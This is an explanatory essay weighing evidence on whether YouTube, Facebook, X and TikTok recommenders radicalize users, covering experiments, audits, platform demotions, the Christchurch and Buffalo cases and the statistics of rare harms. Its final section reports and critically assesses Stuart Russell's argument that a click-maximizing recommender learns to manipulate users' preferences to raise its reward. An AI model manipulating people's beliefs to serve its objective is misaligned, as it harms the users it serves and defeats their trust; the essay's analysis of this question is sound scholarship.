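One smaller experiment focused mainly on radicalization. In *Examining the interactive effects of the filter bubble and the echo chamber*, Wolfowicz, Weisburd and Hasisi (2023) recruited new Twitter users and randomly assigned some of them to use it with as little personalization as possible. According to Wolfowicz's *Bursting the Bubble on Echo Chambers of Radicalization*, this group signed up with new email addresses, turned off the personalization settings and declined every automated recommendation. After three months, both groups answered questions about whether suicide bombings and terrorism can be justified.

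The experiment used new accounts that had no viewing history and followed no one, so it avoids the problem that Gauthier and colleagues identified in the Facebook trials. In effect, it compares people who start with personalization with those who start without it.

But the abstract doesn't report that reducing personalization made people less likely to justify terrorism overall. It reports that the effect depended on the shape of each person's network. One measure of this was the E-I index, which compares a person's ties outside their own group (E) with those inside it (I):

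E-I index = (E − I) / (E + I)

The score is a person's outside ties minus their inside ties, divided by their total ties, so someone with 30 outside ties and 10 inside ones scores +0.5, and someone with the reverse scores −0.5. People with higher scores were less likely to justify suicide bombings in the group with reduced personalization, but the trend was reversed in the group with ordinary Twitter. The same pattern appeared with modularity, a measure of how far a network divides into separate clusters. The researchers conclude that echo chambers may do harm only in combination with personalization.

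On ordinary Twitter, people with more outside contacts were more likely to justify terrorism, the opposite of what we would expect if echo chambers radicalize people. One possible explanation is that personalization picks out the most hostile outsiders, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The comparison is also a problem because the participants were new to Twitter and built their networks during the experiment, so declining recommendations must have affected how they built them. Someone with recommendations on might get an outward-looking network just by accepting Twitter's suggestions, while someone with them off would get one only by being curious enough to look for different views. Comparing people with outward-looking networks in the two groups could then mean comparing passive people with curious ones, and curious people may be less likely to justify terrorism whatever feed they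 use. Random assignment doesn't prevent this, because it made the groups alike only before they began following anyone.

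## Whether the systems studied were still optimizing for engagement alone

In January 2019 YouTube began to recommend fewer conspiracy theories and other videos that come close to breaking its rules. Most of the studies that found little wrong with its recommendations used data from after that date. A critic could accept those results and still believe that a recommender leads people to extreme content if it ranks for engagement and nobody corrects it. Testing that belief takes evidence from before the change, or from platforms that corrected their systems less.

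YouTube hasn't ranked for engagement alone since at least 2011, when, by its own account, it began keeping racy and violent videos out of recommendations. It demoted tabloid-style videos in 2015, but neither step targeted political extremism. In 2017 YouTube limited recommendations, comments and sharing for supremacist videos, and their views fell by 80 percent on average, according to YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* (2019).

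Munger and Phillips based one argument for the importance of demand on the fall in alt-right and alt-lite viewing from mid-2017. The 2017 limits weaken that argument, because they came at about the right time and may have caused some of the fall. They probably don't explain all of it, because the alt-lite's audience shrank too, and the alt-lite disowns white supremacy, so the limits were less likely to affect its videos.

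### What YouTube changed and what it counted

In January 2019, YouTube said it would reduce recommendations of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation, such as miracle cures, flat-earth videos and false claims about the September 11 attacks. The change applied to less than 1 percent of the site's content, and at first only to a very small set of videos in the United States. Human evaluators judge the quality of videos, and software trained on their judgments looks for similar ones. The affected videos stay on the site, people can still find them by searching, and YouTube may still recommend them to a channel's subscribers. By March 2021, YouTube had extended the change to every country where it operates.

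It's unclear how much this affected the far right. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) calls borderline content a "nebulous" class that YouTube declines to define in detail. None of YouTube's three original examples is a political ideology, although it later listed "insensitive or intolerant" among the things its evaluators look for. In June 2019, YouTube also banned Holocaust denial and videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination. Later audits therefore had fewer of the most extreme videos to find, whatever the recommender did.

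YouTube published two figures for the effect of the demotion, both for the United States. The June 2019 figure is a drop of over 50 percent in the views that recommendations brought to borderline content and harmful misinformation, though people often quote it as a drop in watch time. The other, from YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2*, is a 70 percent drop in watch time from recommendations of channels the viewer didn't subscribe to, comparing four weeks in September and October 2019 with January of that year.

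Neither figure measures how much total viewing of these videos fell. If a quarter of the watch time came from such recommendations, cutting that part by 70 percent would reduce the total by only 17.5 percent. YouTube has said that borderline content gets most of its views from sources other than recommendations, but it said this after the cut. If other viewing stayed the same, recommendations could have supplied up to about 77 percent of the viewing before the cut and still less than half after it.

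Here is how the main YouTube studies fit with these changes:

| Evidence | Period covered | Changes aimed at extreme or borderline videos |
|---|---|---|
| Related-video lists of O'Callaghan and colleagues | About 2012–2013 | None announced |
| Commenters who moved to the alt-right | 2017 to 2018 | Limits on supremacist videos from 2017 |
| Browsing panel of Hosseinmardi and colleagues | 2016 to 2019 | The same limits, then demotion in the last year |
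| Simulated walks by Ribeiro and colleagues | May to July 2019 | Demotion under way, new hate-speech ban |
| Browser-extension study by Chen and colleagues | July to December 2020 | Both in force |
| Bots with copied viewing histories | Early 2023 | Both in force |

### Fifteen months of conspiracy recommendations

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, checked YouTube's claims from outside. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they took the newest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels and collected the first 20 videos that YouTube suggested watching next. They weren't logged in, so the suggestions weren't personalized. They kept each day's thousand most recommended videos and used software to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its transcript, title,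 description, tags and comments. They analyzed more than 8 million recommendations in total.

The share of recommendations that were conspiratorial peaked at almost 10 percent in late 2018. It fell steadily from April 2019, reached 3 percent around the start of June, and then rose again. Faddoul and colleagues also calculated a share that gives more weight to recommendations shown beside popular videos, because more people see those. This weighted share peaked at almost 6 percent, and by the end of the study it was only 40 percent below its level when YouTube announced the change.

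YouTube's figures are mostly consistent with the first measure, but the second better reflects what the audience saw. YouTube measured its 70 percent decline from January 2019, soon after a peak, so part of the decline might have happened without any demotion.

There is good evidence that YouTube caused much of the decline. Before April 2019, ten channels, including conspiracy theorist David Icke's, accounted for over 20 percent of conspiratorial recommendations. Afterward they accounted for less than 0.5 percent, a drop too abrupt to be explained by a change in viewers' tastes. YouTube rarely recommended conspiratorial videos about the flat earth, miracle cures or September 11, or about the coronavirus in early 2020, but it still recommended QAnon videos. So it was better at suppressing the theories its staff had singled out than at suppressing others.

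Faddoul and colleagues suggest that the rebound occurred because creators learned to get around the demotion, YouTube automated work that people had been doing, or it relaxed its standards because engagement or satisfaction fell. Five channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, went from supplying under 0.5 percent of the conspiratorial recommendations to supplying 25 percent. Misclassification by the researchers' software may explain part of that increase. Comments determined about half of each video's score, so a documentary about the pyramids could look conspiratorial because its viewers wrote about aliens. When the researchers checked the software against human judgment, 78 percent of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and they adjusted their estimates for such errors.

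The audit shows that the recommender of late 2018 suggested conspiracy videos noticeably more often than the version most researchers studied. Ribeiro and colleagues ran their simulated walks when these recommendations were close to their low point, which makes it more plausible that, as they suspected, YouTube had recommended more extreme videos before they started. But the audit doesn't show whether anyone watched the recommended videos, and conspiracy theories about NASA aren't far-right politics.

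### Evidence from less corrected systems

The study by O'Callaghan and colleagues is one of the few measurements of YouTube from before its first announced steps against extreme politics. They started with channels that extreme-right Twitter accounts had linked to, and for each one they ranked the ten channels whose videos YouTube listed as most closely related. They analyzed 6,573 extreme-right channels in the English-language data and 1,123 in the German. In both, most of the related channels were also extreme-right, and the most common type was the same as the starting channel's. Ninety-four percent of the starting channels appeared in the top ten for at least one other starting channel, so a viewer who followed related videos could easily keep returning to the same channels.

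In 2019, by contrast, Ledwich and Zaitsev found that "White Identitarian" channels got almost no recommendations from anywhere. YouTube seems to have weakened the links between these channels, although the two studies used different methods and O'Callaghan's team counted some electoral parties as extreme. The older study starts with someone already watching extreme-right videos, so it doesn't test whether YouTube led ordinary viewers to them. The researchers acknowledge that some might see their results as a recommender working correctly.

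Facebook's own figures come closer to showing how people enter extreme communities. *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020), a Wall Street Journal report, describes a 2016 internal presentation by Monica Lee, a sociologist at the company. She had found extremist content thriving in more than a third of large German political groups on Facebook. According to the presentation, 64 percent of all joins to extremist groups were due to Facebook's recommendation tools, mostly "Groups You Should Join" and "Discover". It concluded, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem." Other employees told the reporters that the problem was not unique to Germany or to groups.

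Joining a group matters more than watching a video because a person joins once and can then see the group's posts for years. Facebook's 64 percent figure counts only joins, while YouTube's referral data don't separate a viewer's first far-right video from later ones.

But the figure lacks a comparison with other kinds of groups. If recommendations also produced 64 percent of joins to gardening groups, Facebook was recommending groups in general and not favoring extremist ones. The newspaper report also doesn't explain how Facebook decided that a join was "due to" a recommendation, or how many of these people would have found the group anyway. That number might be fairly low, since most of the German groups were private or secret and so harder to find by chance. The 64 percent figure is still the best evidence that a recommender with little correction helped extremist communities grow, and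 it comes from people who had access to the data.

Two years later, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why this might happen. In a November 2018 note, which Facebook (2020) later sent to Dutch officials, he wrote that people engage more with content, on average, the closer it gets to breaking the rules. This was true wherever the company drew the line, and "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". The pattern held for nearly every category, including revealing photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech, and he thought it might apply to groups and pages as well. He argued that banning more content wouldn't help, because posts close to the new line would get the extra engagement. His remedy was to distribute posts less the closer they came to the line.

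YouTube denies that borderline content is more engaging on average. It reports that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months after it demoted tabloid-style videos. Both companies could be right, since a post can attract many angry comments without keeping anyone on the site for long. Neither published the underlying data. YouTube also points out that flat-earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the earth is round, but this is weak evidence because YouTube demotes flat-earth videos.

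A demotion that works for the average user can also fail for an enthusiast. Suppose an ordinary post scores 1, and a borderline post scores 1.5 for most people and 5 for an enthusiast. Halving the borderline post's score lowers it to 0.75 for most people, below the ordinary post, but only to 2.5 for the enthusiast, still above it. Researchers who audited only typical users would conclude that the demotion worked.

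Facebook was slow to apply such corrections to divisive posts. Its ranking gave more influence to people who reacted to more posts, and the most active accounts were far more partisan than average. Horwitz and Seetharaman report that when engineers proposed reducing this influence, Zuckerberg approved the change but cut its strength by 80 percent. A later Journal article, in the records of the U.S. Congress (2021), reports that he resisted some fixes to the 2018 ranking because he worried they would reduce engagement.

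Facebook's *Investments to Fight Polarization* (2020) replied that the first article had ignored dozens of other changes. One of its examples was the 2018 decision to favor posts from friends and family. European political parties said the same overhaul had pushed them toward attacks.

### What the 2016–2019 panel could have detected

The browsing panel of Hosseinmardi and colleagues is the best counter-evidence, because three of its four years came before YouTube's 2019 change and it showed no drift toward far-right videos within long sessions. Including 2019 is unlikely to have hidden a large effect. If far-right videos had become 40 percent more common by the end of long sessions in 2016 to 2018 but no more common in 2019, and 2019 accounted for about a third of far-right viewing, the combined data would still show a rise of roughly 27 percent.

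The lack of drift could mean that movements in opposite directions cancelled out. Fifty people might arrive from Infowars, watch one far-right video and finish with music, while fifty others start with music and finish with a far-right video. Far-right videos would then be equally common at the beginning and the end, although half of these people had moved toward them. This is a realistic possibility because so many far-right views came straight from outside websites. The result rules out movement toward the far right that exceeds the movement away from it, but not a smaller movement.

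The drift test also left out most sessions, since 80 percent contained only one video and drift requires at least two. Long sessions are still a reasonable place to look for the rabbit hole that journalists described.

The data also omit some passive viewing. Nielsen counted only the video in the foreground, so videos autoplaying in another browser tab would be left out.

Far-right channels had a larger share of watch time in 2019, the year YouTube demoted borderline content, than in 2016. This fits poorly with the idea that recommendations had built their audience, because the share should have fallen if that audience had depended heavily on recommendations. But YouTube may have demoted few of these channels, given how vaguely it defined borderline content.

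The panel could help settle this, since it has data from before and after January 2019. If demotion had an effect, views of far-right videos that came from other videos and the homepage should have dropped relative to those from outside websites. The published referral table combines all four years, so it can't show whether they did.

Even so, the panel is good evidence that YouTube wasn't rapidly pulling large numbers of desktop viewers to the far right before 2019.

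### Ranking and moderation in 2025 and 2026

The 2020 election trials took place partly under emergency ranking measures, and Meta has changed direction twice since then. In early 2021, Zuckerberg said Facebook would keep political groups out of its recommendations and was considering showing less politics in the feed (ABC17 News, *After building a radicalization engine*). According to the technology blog Daring Fireball (2025), Meta chose in the following years to avoid controversial content even if that reduced engagement.

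In January 2025 Meta reversed much of this. *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* (Hendrix, 2025) reports that the company replaced fact-checking in the United States with notes written by users and dropped some restrictions on what people can say about immigration and gender. The 64 percent figure therefore describes a system Facebook has since changed, and the null results from 2020 may not apply to a feed with looser rules. The trial of five alternative rankings ran from September 2024 to February 2025, so its Facebook results come from both before and after the reversal.

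YouTube's recent changes mostly concern mass-produced AI videos. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube removed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views and began testing viewer surveys to identify low-quality AI content. In July 2026, YouTube clarified that channels can't earn advertising money from repetitive or emotionally manipulative videos, or from ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive subjects (TechNews, *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」！鎖定 AI 公式化與情緒操弄影片，收緊營利規則*, 2026). That might discourage some angry political videos, but creators who live on donations have less advertising income to lose.

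None of this gives much reason to discard the results on ordinary YouTube recommendations from 2020 to 2023. The findings on Shorts are less secure. *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (MediaPost, 2026) reported in October that YouTube would start favoring original videos in Shorts. If many of the misogynist clips in the Dublin test were copies, the teenage boys' accounts could get different recommendations today.

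TikTok's American business passed to a new joint venture in January 2026, with a plan to retrain the recommender on American users' data. Audits from the 2024 election may no longer describe what Americans see, but tests in Europe are less affected.

X has changed the most visibly. In July 2026 it fixed a fault that may have put too many posts from strangers into people's feeds, according to MediaPost's *X* (2026). In August it published the weights its ranking was using, along with its penalties for negative reactions, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026). Copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like.

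*X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, by Mick, an X user who studies each release of the code, gives the weights for December 2026. A predicted like adds 0.708 points to a post's score, a predicted reply between two people who follow each other adds 20, and a predicted "not interested" subtracts 55.72. A 4 percent chance of such a reply therefore adds 0.8 points, while a 2 percent chance of "not interested" subtracts 1.11. X has also written code that cancels the reply points of posts that fish for replies, though Mick couldn't confirm that it is switched on. Another feature, which is unused, would lower the scores of strangers' posts that get unusually many reposts for their likes, a pattern X calls "negativity".

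Because of these weights, several older findings may not apply to the current feed. Milli and colleagues measured the extra anger in Twitter's ranking in February 2023, and Gauthier and colleagues found the shift toward conservative positions that summer. Epstein and colleagues suspected that X promoted posts that clashed with users' values in 2024 because it weighted replies heavily. That explanation is weaker if irritated readers' reactions now count so strongly against a post. But X still ranks posts by predicted reactions, and users who enjoy arguing may never press "not interested".

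X also adjusts the system often. Mick counts five different values for the "not interested" penalty since August, so a seven-week experiment like the one in 2023 could now span three of them.

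## Whether small averages can hide serious harm to a few people

Very few people become violent extremists, whatever feed they use. So a trial can find no average effect even if the ranking it tested pushes some users toward violence.

Suppose a feed moves one user in 1,000 three standard deviations toward approving of political violence and doesn't affect anyone else. Among some 250 million American users, that would be 250,000 people, but the average would shift by only 0.003 standard deviations. In the Facebook trials of 2020, researchers couldn't reliably distinguish even a shift of 0.03, ten times as large, from zero.

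Counting people at the extreme end of the scale, instead of averaging, helps only a little. If 23,000 volunteers are split into two equal groups and 1 percent of them already approve of violence, each group contains about 115 such people. The feed then adds 11 or 12 to one group, but chance alone often makes two groups like these differ by 15.

### What zero cases in 1,181 people can rule out

There is a simple way to work out how much harm a study could have missed. Suppose researchers follow *n* randomly chosen people and none of them shows some outcome. If the true share in the population is *p*, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5 percent:

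(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If there were no cases among the 1,181 participants in Chen's browser-extension study, the upper bound on the rate would be 3/1,181, or about 0.25 percent. That would be about 635,000 people out of 250 million users.

This is only an illustration, because the study didn't measure violence and its participants weren't a simple random sample. Chen and colleagues offered the extension only to survey respondents who used Chrome or Firefox. In the general sample, 778 of 2,000 people installed it, but only 97 of the 1,000 people recruited for their high resentment did. If people close to violence are even less willing to install tracking software, a real study could miss more of them than the formula allows for.

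The upper bound is the largest number of cases the study can't rule out. It isn't evidence of harm, and the true number could still be zero. If YouTube's recommendations had steered none of the 1,181 people away from violence, the same calculation would allow for as many as 635,000 Americans whom they had.

To lower the bound to one in 100,000, or 2,500 Americans, researchers would need to study about 300,000 people and find no cases. The Nielsen panel of 2016 to 2019 was about that large, but it recorded people's browsing, not what they did afterward.

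### Choosing a denominator

Much of the disagreement about whether extreme content is a big problem on YouTube comes from dividing by different things. Here are some earlier results, stated two ways:

| Exposure | Measured by activity | Measured by people or accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Far-right channels, Nielsen panel | 0.30% of watch time in 2019 | About 335,000 Americans in an average month |
| Extremist channels, Chen and colleagues | 0.51% of views | 6.1% of participants |
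| Recommendations that took nonsubscribers to more extreme types of channel, Chen and colleagues | 0.01% of video visits | 3.0% of participants |
| Problematic channels, Haroon's bots | At most 2.5% of recommendations at any step | 36.1% of bots |

People who think the danger is exaggerated tend to quote the percentages in the middle column. When YouTube announced its 2019 demotion, it said the change would affect less than 1 percent of its content. Critics prefer the counts in the right-hand column, or a total without a denominator, such as the Combat Antisemitism Movement's estimate that 100 Instagram posts reached 150 to 280 million users. Researchers also choose which figure to emphasize. Hosseinmardi and colleagues stress the small percentage in their abstract and give the monthly figure of 335,209 Americans later in the paper, where they warn that small percentages can mean large numbers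 on a site as big as YouTube.

A share of activity is a poor measure of harm. If everyone watched twice as many football highlights, the far-right share of viewing would fall even if people watched just as many far-right videos as before. Counting the people who watch far-right videos is better, but it treats someone who clicked on one clip and closed it the same as someone who watches for three hours a night.

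The length of the period also matters. If the same 335,000 people watched far-right channels every month for four years, the total audience was 335,000. If entirely new people watched each month, it was 16 million. The actual total is somewhere in between.

Even the size of the audience is uncertain. The Nielsen figure of 335,000 must be a projection, since the panel had fewer members than that. If the viewers were entirely new each month, five months would total 1.7 million people, or 0.7 percent of 250 million. Chen and colleagues found 6.1 percent over about the same length of time. They used a different list of channels and recorded an election season, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues were deliberately cautious in labeling missing videos, but a nearly tenfold gap is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

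None of these figures measures harm by itself. For that we need one more quantity:

people harmed = people exposed × extra risk for each person exposed

About 1 percent of Chen's participants followed a recommendation to an extremist video that met all four of the study's rabbit-hole conditions. One percent of 250 million users would be 2.5 million people. If the experience made one in 100,000 of them violent, it would produce 25 more violent extremists, which is a lot when a single attacker can kill dozens of people. If the extra risk were one in ten million, it would probably produce none. Neither panel measured that risk, so people have looked for it in the histories of those who did become violent.

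### What the New Zealand inquiry concluded about YouTube

On March 15, 2019, an Australian white supremacist murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. New Zealand's royal commission on the attack reported the next year. The attacker told the commission that he seldom commented on extreme right-wing sites and that YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him. The commission found this consistent with the evidence it had seen.

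The Royal Commission of Inquiry listed 4chan and 8chan (anonymous message boards popular with the far right), other discussion sites and YouTube, and wrote that exposure to such content "may have contributed to his actions" and that it was plausible to conclude that it did. It thought the attack resulted very much from a combination of his personality, political views, money from his father and an isolated way of life. Many people still took the report as a finding against YouTube. The security-policy site Lawfare wrote that the report made clear YouTube had played a central role in motivating him, which is a stronger claim than the commission made.

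The commission also reported no evidence of "personalised encouragement", but that phrase comes from a discussion of whether other people had encouraged him, so it doesn't rule out a role for the recommender. The finding about YouTube concerns what he watched and leaves open whether he searched for the videos, followed links to them or accepted recommendations.

Some of the evidence came from the Christchurch terrorist himself, who had every reason to mislead. In The Conversation's *Christchurch terrorist discussed attacks online a year before carrying them out*, the political scientist Chris Wilson and his colleagues describe searching 4chan for his posts. The board displays the time and country of each anonymous post, so they compared these with his known travels. They also looked for his habitual phrases and grammatical mistakes. By 2015 he was calling for mass violence against people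 of color and praising the man who had just murdered nine Black worshippers in Charleston. In 2018 he wrote "I have a plan to stop it" about mosques in the area where he lived.

Wilson and Michal Dziwulski published a book on the case in 2026. The University of Auckland's *Christchurch terror attack* (2026) reports that they had by then found 400 posts from the five years before the attack, and that Wilson dismisses what the attacker told investigators as "propaganda and lies". Nobody can attribute anonymous posts with complete certainty, but the researchers say they left out posts that matched only one or two of their indicators.

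Wilson's team considers the 4chan community crucial to the attacker's radicalization. 4chan doesn't give each user a personalized feed, so if the team is right, the most famous example used against YouTube's recommender is largely an example of people encouraging each other on a message board. YouTube could still have contributed, especially before 2015. The commission had no doubt that he had done far more online than it could reconstruct.

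A coroner's inquest might find out more. In *Decision of Coroner B Windley as to Scope of Issues for Inquiry*, Deputy Chief Coroner Brigitte Windley (2022) said she would examine whether the mosque shooter's online activity played a material role in his radicalization, particularly between 2014 and 2017. The public broadcaster RNZ (2025) reported that the inquest adjourned unfinished after survivors and families objected to her calling him as a witness. *Families turn to court in bid to silence mosque shooter* (Hutton, 2026) describes their case at the Court of Appeal in March 2026. According to Wilson, the evidence submitted to the royal commission is permanently suppressed, so researchers have no access to it.

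### The Buffalo lawsuits

On May 14, 2022, Payton Gendron, a white teenager, killed ten Black people and wounded three others at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York. That October the state's attorney general reported that racist and violent content "on 4chan, Reddit, and elsewhere" had radicalized him, according to Axios' *Buffalo mass shooting suspect was "radicalized" online, New York officials say* (2022). Survivors and victims' families sued the owners of those sites and of several larger ones, including YouTube, Facebook and Instagram.

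The suits make two causal claims. The first, as Knight Institute's *Patterson v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) summarizes it, is that the platforms radicalized Gendron by recommending racist and violent content. The second is that they addicted him, regardless of what he watched, and that the addiction isolated him, damaged his mental health and drove him to violence. The brief that the law firm Gupta Wessler (2026) filed for the plaintiffs relies mainly on the addiction claim, because Section 230, a federal law, stops courts from treating internet companies as the publishers of what their users post. A claim that doesn't depend on the posts therefore has a better chance.

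Addiction is a weaker explanation of the crime, though. Gendron's diary supports the claim that he was addicted. He called himself "a literal addict to my phone" and wrote that he had probably spent years of his life online. But many teenagers could write that, and compulsive scrolling doesn't explain why he drove to a Black neighborhood to kill people. Explaining that requires the racist content, and in court in 2023 Gendron himself blamed hatred and his belief in things he had read online.

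The brief also describes him as starting on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube in his early teens and moving on to Reddit, Discord and 4chan. A gateway theory predicts this order, but many boys his age would have discovered these sites in the same order.

A trial judge let the suits proceed in March 2024, but an appeals court reversed that decision in July 2025 (Lindley, 2025, *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc*). On November 23, 2026, New York's highest court upheld the dismissal by four votes to three (Associated Press, in WGAU's *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, 2026). According to the law professor Eric Goldman's *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting* (2026), the majority held that Gendron's actions were too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how Meta, Alphabet and Reddit designed their platforms, and so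 broke the chain of causation. For Discord, Twitch, Amazon and 4chan, it held that the plaintiffs had never specified the addictive features.

Judge Caitlin Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed that the plaintiffs had properly alleged addictive design and had little doubt that someone could link such design to mental health harm in young users. But she warned that liability would "sweep broadly, to say the least" if a correlation between social media use and some harmful act were enough to establish it. The majority limited its ruling to cases like this one, in which the allegedly addictive features harmed the killer rather than the plaintiffs directly. The three dissenters would have let the families try to prove their case against the larger companies.

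The judges ruled for the companies after taking the families' allegations as true and asking whether they would be enough to support their claims. They did not weigh evidence on whether recommendations had influenced Gendron. Foreseeability in law also differs from causation. A company with a billion users can expect a one-in-a-million event to happen about a thousand times, even though it can't foresee which users will be involved.

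The plaintiffs' lawyers were still considering their options the day after the ruling. Some of the families had already settled with other defendants in February 2026. Those defendants were the maker of a magazine lock, the gun dealer and Gendron's parents, according to Giffords' *Patterson, et al. v. Meta, et al*.

### Why attackers' histories can't supply a rate

The Buffalo complaints cite mass shooters' manifestos as evidence that heavy social media use "goes hand-in-hand with mass shootings". But young people in general tend to use social media heavily. In Chen's study, 91 percent of participants visited YouTube within a few months. Even if YouTube had no effect on violence, we would still expect about nine in ten attackers to have used it.

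Even a more telling detail, such as a history of clicking on recommended white nationalist videos, has this problem. Investigators can find out what share of attackers had that history. To know how dangerous the recommendations are, we need the share of people with that history who became attackers, and investigators don't investigate people who watched the same videos and lost interest.

Interviews with former extremists also can't establish how much recommendations contributed to their radicalization. They include only people who left the movement and are willing to talk about it. These people reconstruct their motives years later, after hearing other people's theories, and blaming the algorithm is easier to live with than some other explanations. Caleb Cain's account of his years on the far right is believable and detailed, but he can't know what he would have become on a YouTube without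 recommendations.

Interviews are much better at showing how recruitment can work. A former extremist can describe what came first, whom he talked to, and whether a video changed his mind or expressed what he already felt. If his account data survive, researchers can check his memory against them. A few such cases could prove that recommendations sometimes introduce people to a movement they later join, but not how often this happens.

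### Designs that could detect rare harm

A case-control study adds the missing comparison. Researchers start with people who committed extremist violence, find similar people who didn't, and look back at what platforms had recommended to each group. Suppose 5 of 50 attackers had followed recommendations to extremist channels, compared with 10 of 1,000 similar people. The odds ratio compares the two groups:

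odds ratio = (5 × 990) / (45 × 10) = 11

For an outcome this rare, that means exposed people had about eleven times the risk. If there were no connection, we would expect an average of 0.5 exposed attackers among the 50, so finding five by chance would be very unlikely. Doctors study the causes of rare diseases this way, and the method requires dozens of cases instead of millions of volunteers.

Deciding who counts as similar is hard. Men who are already full of hatred get more extremist recommendations and commit more violence, so comparing them with ordinary users would make the recommender look responsible for the effects of their hatred. The comparison group should match the attackers in interests and viewing before the first extremist recommendation. Only the platforms are likely to have records going back that far, and they can't see what happened on 4chan.

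The other approach is to track a very large number of accounts over time and link them to later convictions. A platform could withhold recommendations for extremist channels from a randomly chosen group, so that differences in demand would not explain a difference in convictions. But if one person in 100,000 commits extremist violence under one system and two under the other, researchers would need about 2.4 million people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A platform could run a study that large, but university researchers relying on a browser extension could not.

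A study of less rare outcomes, such as making threats or joining an extremist group, would need far fewer people. Its results would be less conclusive about violence, because most people who join such a group never attack anyone.

Privacy and legal risk are bigger obstacles to studying this harm than statistics. Platforms hold the recommendation logs, and courts and police hold the records of violence. Joining the two means identifying people by name alongside everything they have watched, a serious intrusion on the millions who did nothing wrong. For privacy reasons, Chen and colleagues couldn't publish even their volunteers' raw browsing data. A company that ran the study and found an effect would also create evidence for lawsuits against it. A trial in the Buffalo case might have made some of Gendron's records public, but the case was dismissed before the plaintiffs could obtain them through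 the court.

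## What the evidence implies for claims that blind optimization causes large harms

Some AI researchers treat recommenders as an early warning about AI in general. They worry about blind optimization, which means selecting whatever scores best on a measure, without anyone intending the side effects. They argue that if a simple system optimized for clicks has already damaged politics, a far more capable one with a badly chosen goal could do much more damage. Their argument depends on both whether the harm happened and why.

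### Russell's argument

The best-known version of this claim comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He describes a recommender designed to maximize clicks. Russell writes that the solution is "to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show users things they like to click on, as most people would expect. It is easier to supply a predictable user with items he will click on, and Russell thinks people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In his account, the algorithm learns to alter the user's mind because doing so increases its reward. He lists the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, and asks readers to imagine what "a really intelligent algorithm would be able to do".

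He has kept to this view. In a video interview for the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), he said that nudging people hundreds of times a day can move their beliefs and preferences a long way. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of one of his talks, he considers the effect an unintended by-product of design, though he thinks the revenue pressures companies to leave the design alone.

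In *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms*, written for the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative, Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues (2022) argue more cautiously that the feedback loop in a recommender's training may lead users into narrower and narrower material, "in directions they might not otherwise have travelled". People are also slightly more likely to share content that expresses outrage, attacks opponents or is false, and repeated retraining could compound these biases. If each round of retraining raised the hostile share of a feed by 2 percent of its current level, fifty rounds would multiply it by 2.7. But the bias may not compound. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, the share of very-right videos on the up-next trail was highest at the first step.

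Russell's version has a gap. Platforms earn money from clicks, and a user who ignores every video is perfectly predictable but earns them nothing. For Russell's version to hold, people with extreme views would have to click more as well as being easier to predict. That may be true, but none of the audits or panel studies measured it.

### Four premises

Recommenders are an example of blind optimization causing great harm only if four things are true: companies optimized a proxy, nobody intended the harm, the optimization, not existing demand, caused the harm, and the harm was large.

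There is little doubt that the platforms optimize for engagement as a proxy. Twitter published its engagement weights, and YouTube has described how it moved from clicks to watch time. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans’ values and irrationalities* (2022) describes how Netflix started with customers' ratings of DVDs, found their behavior more useful for its business, and moved on to engagement and eventually to retention. The proxy also differs from what users say they want, since participants in the Twitter audit liked the ranked feed's political tweets less than the chronological feed's. Russell's description is a little out of date because YouTube stopped ranking by clicks in 2012, before most of the events in this dispute, but watch time is also a measure of engagement.

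The second premise is true only in a narrow sense. There is no sign that any of these companies set out to create extremists. But Guillaume Chaslot called the consequences of YouTube's design "not unpredictable", and a Facebook sociologist told her colleagues in 2016 that the company's recommendations were making extremism worse. A company that knows its product is causing harm and keeps selling it isn't acting blindly, even if it doesn't intend the harm. Facebook knew about the problem from about 2016, so what happened afterward is at least as much evidence about how companies make decisions as about what algorithms do. Better measurement would help a company that doesn't know about a harm much more than one that knows and is worried about its revenue.

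The argument about radicalization is weakest on causation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write in their paper on bots with copied viewing histories that no studies support the alarming claims in the early anecdotal accounts. Their experiment found a moderating effect, though only on YouTube after its 2019 changes and only for people whose tastes had already formed. There is better evidence that ranking causes milder effects, such as the shift in opinions among people who switched to X's ranked feed.

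The premise also sets up a false choice if users and algorithms produce the harm together, as Narayanan argues in his Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Suppose a resentful man would never have found a certain channel without a recommendation, and a contented man would have ignored the same recommendation. Then the resentful man's viewing required both the recommendation and his resentment, and it makes no sense to divide responsibility between them by percentage. Russell's argument requires that the harm would have been much smaller under some other way of choosing what to show, not that the optimizer was the only cause.

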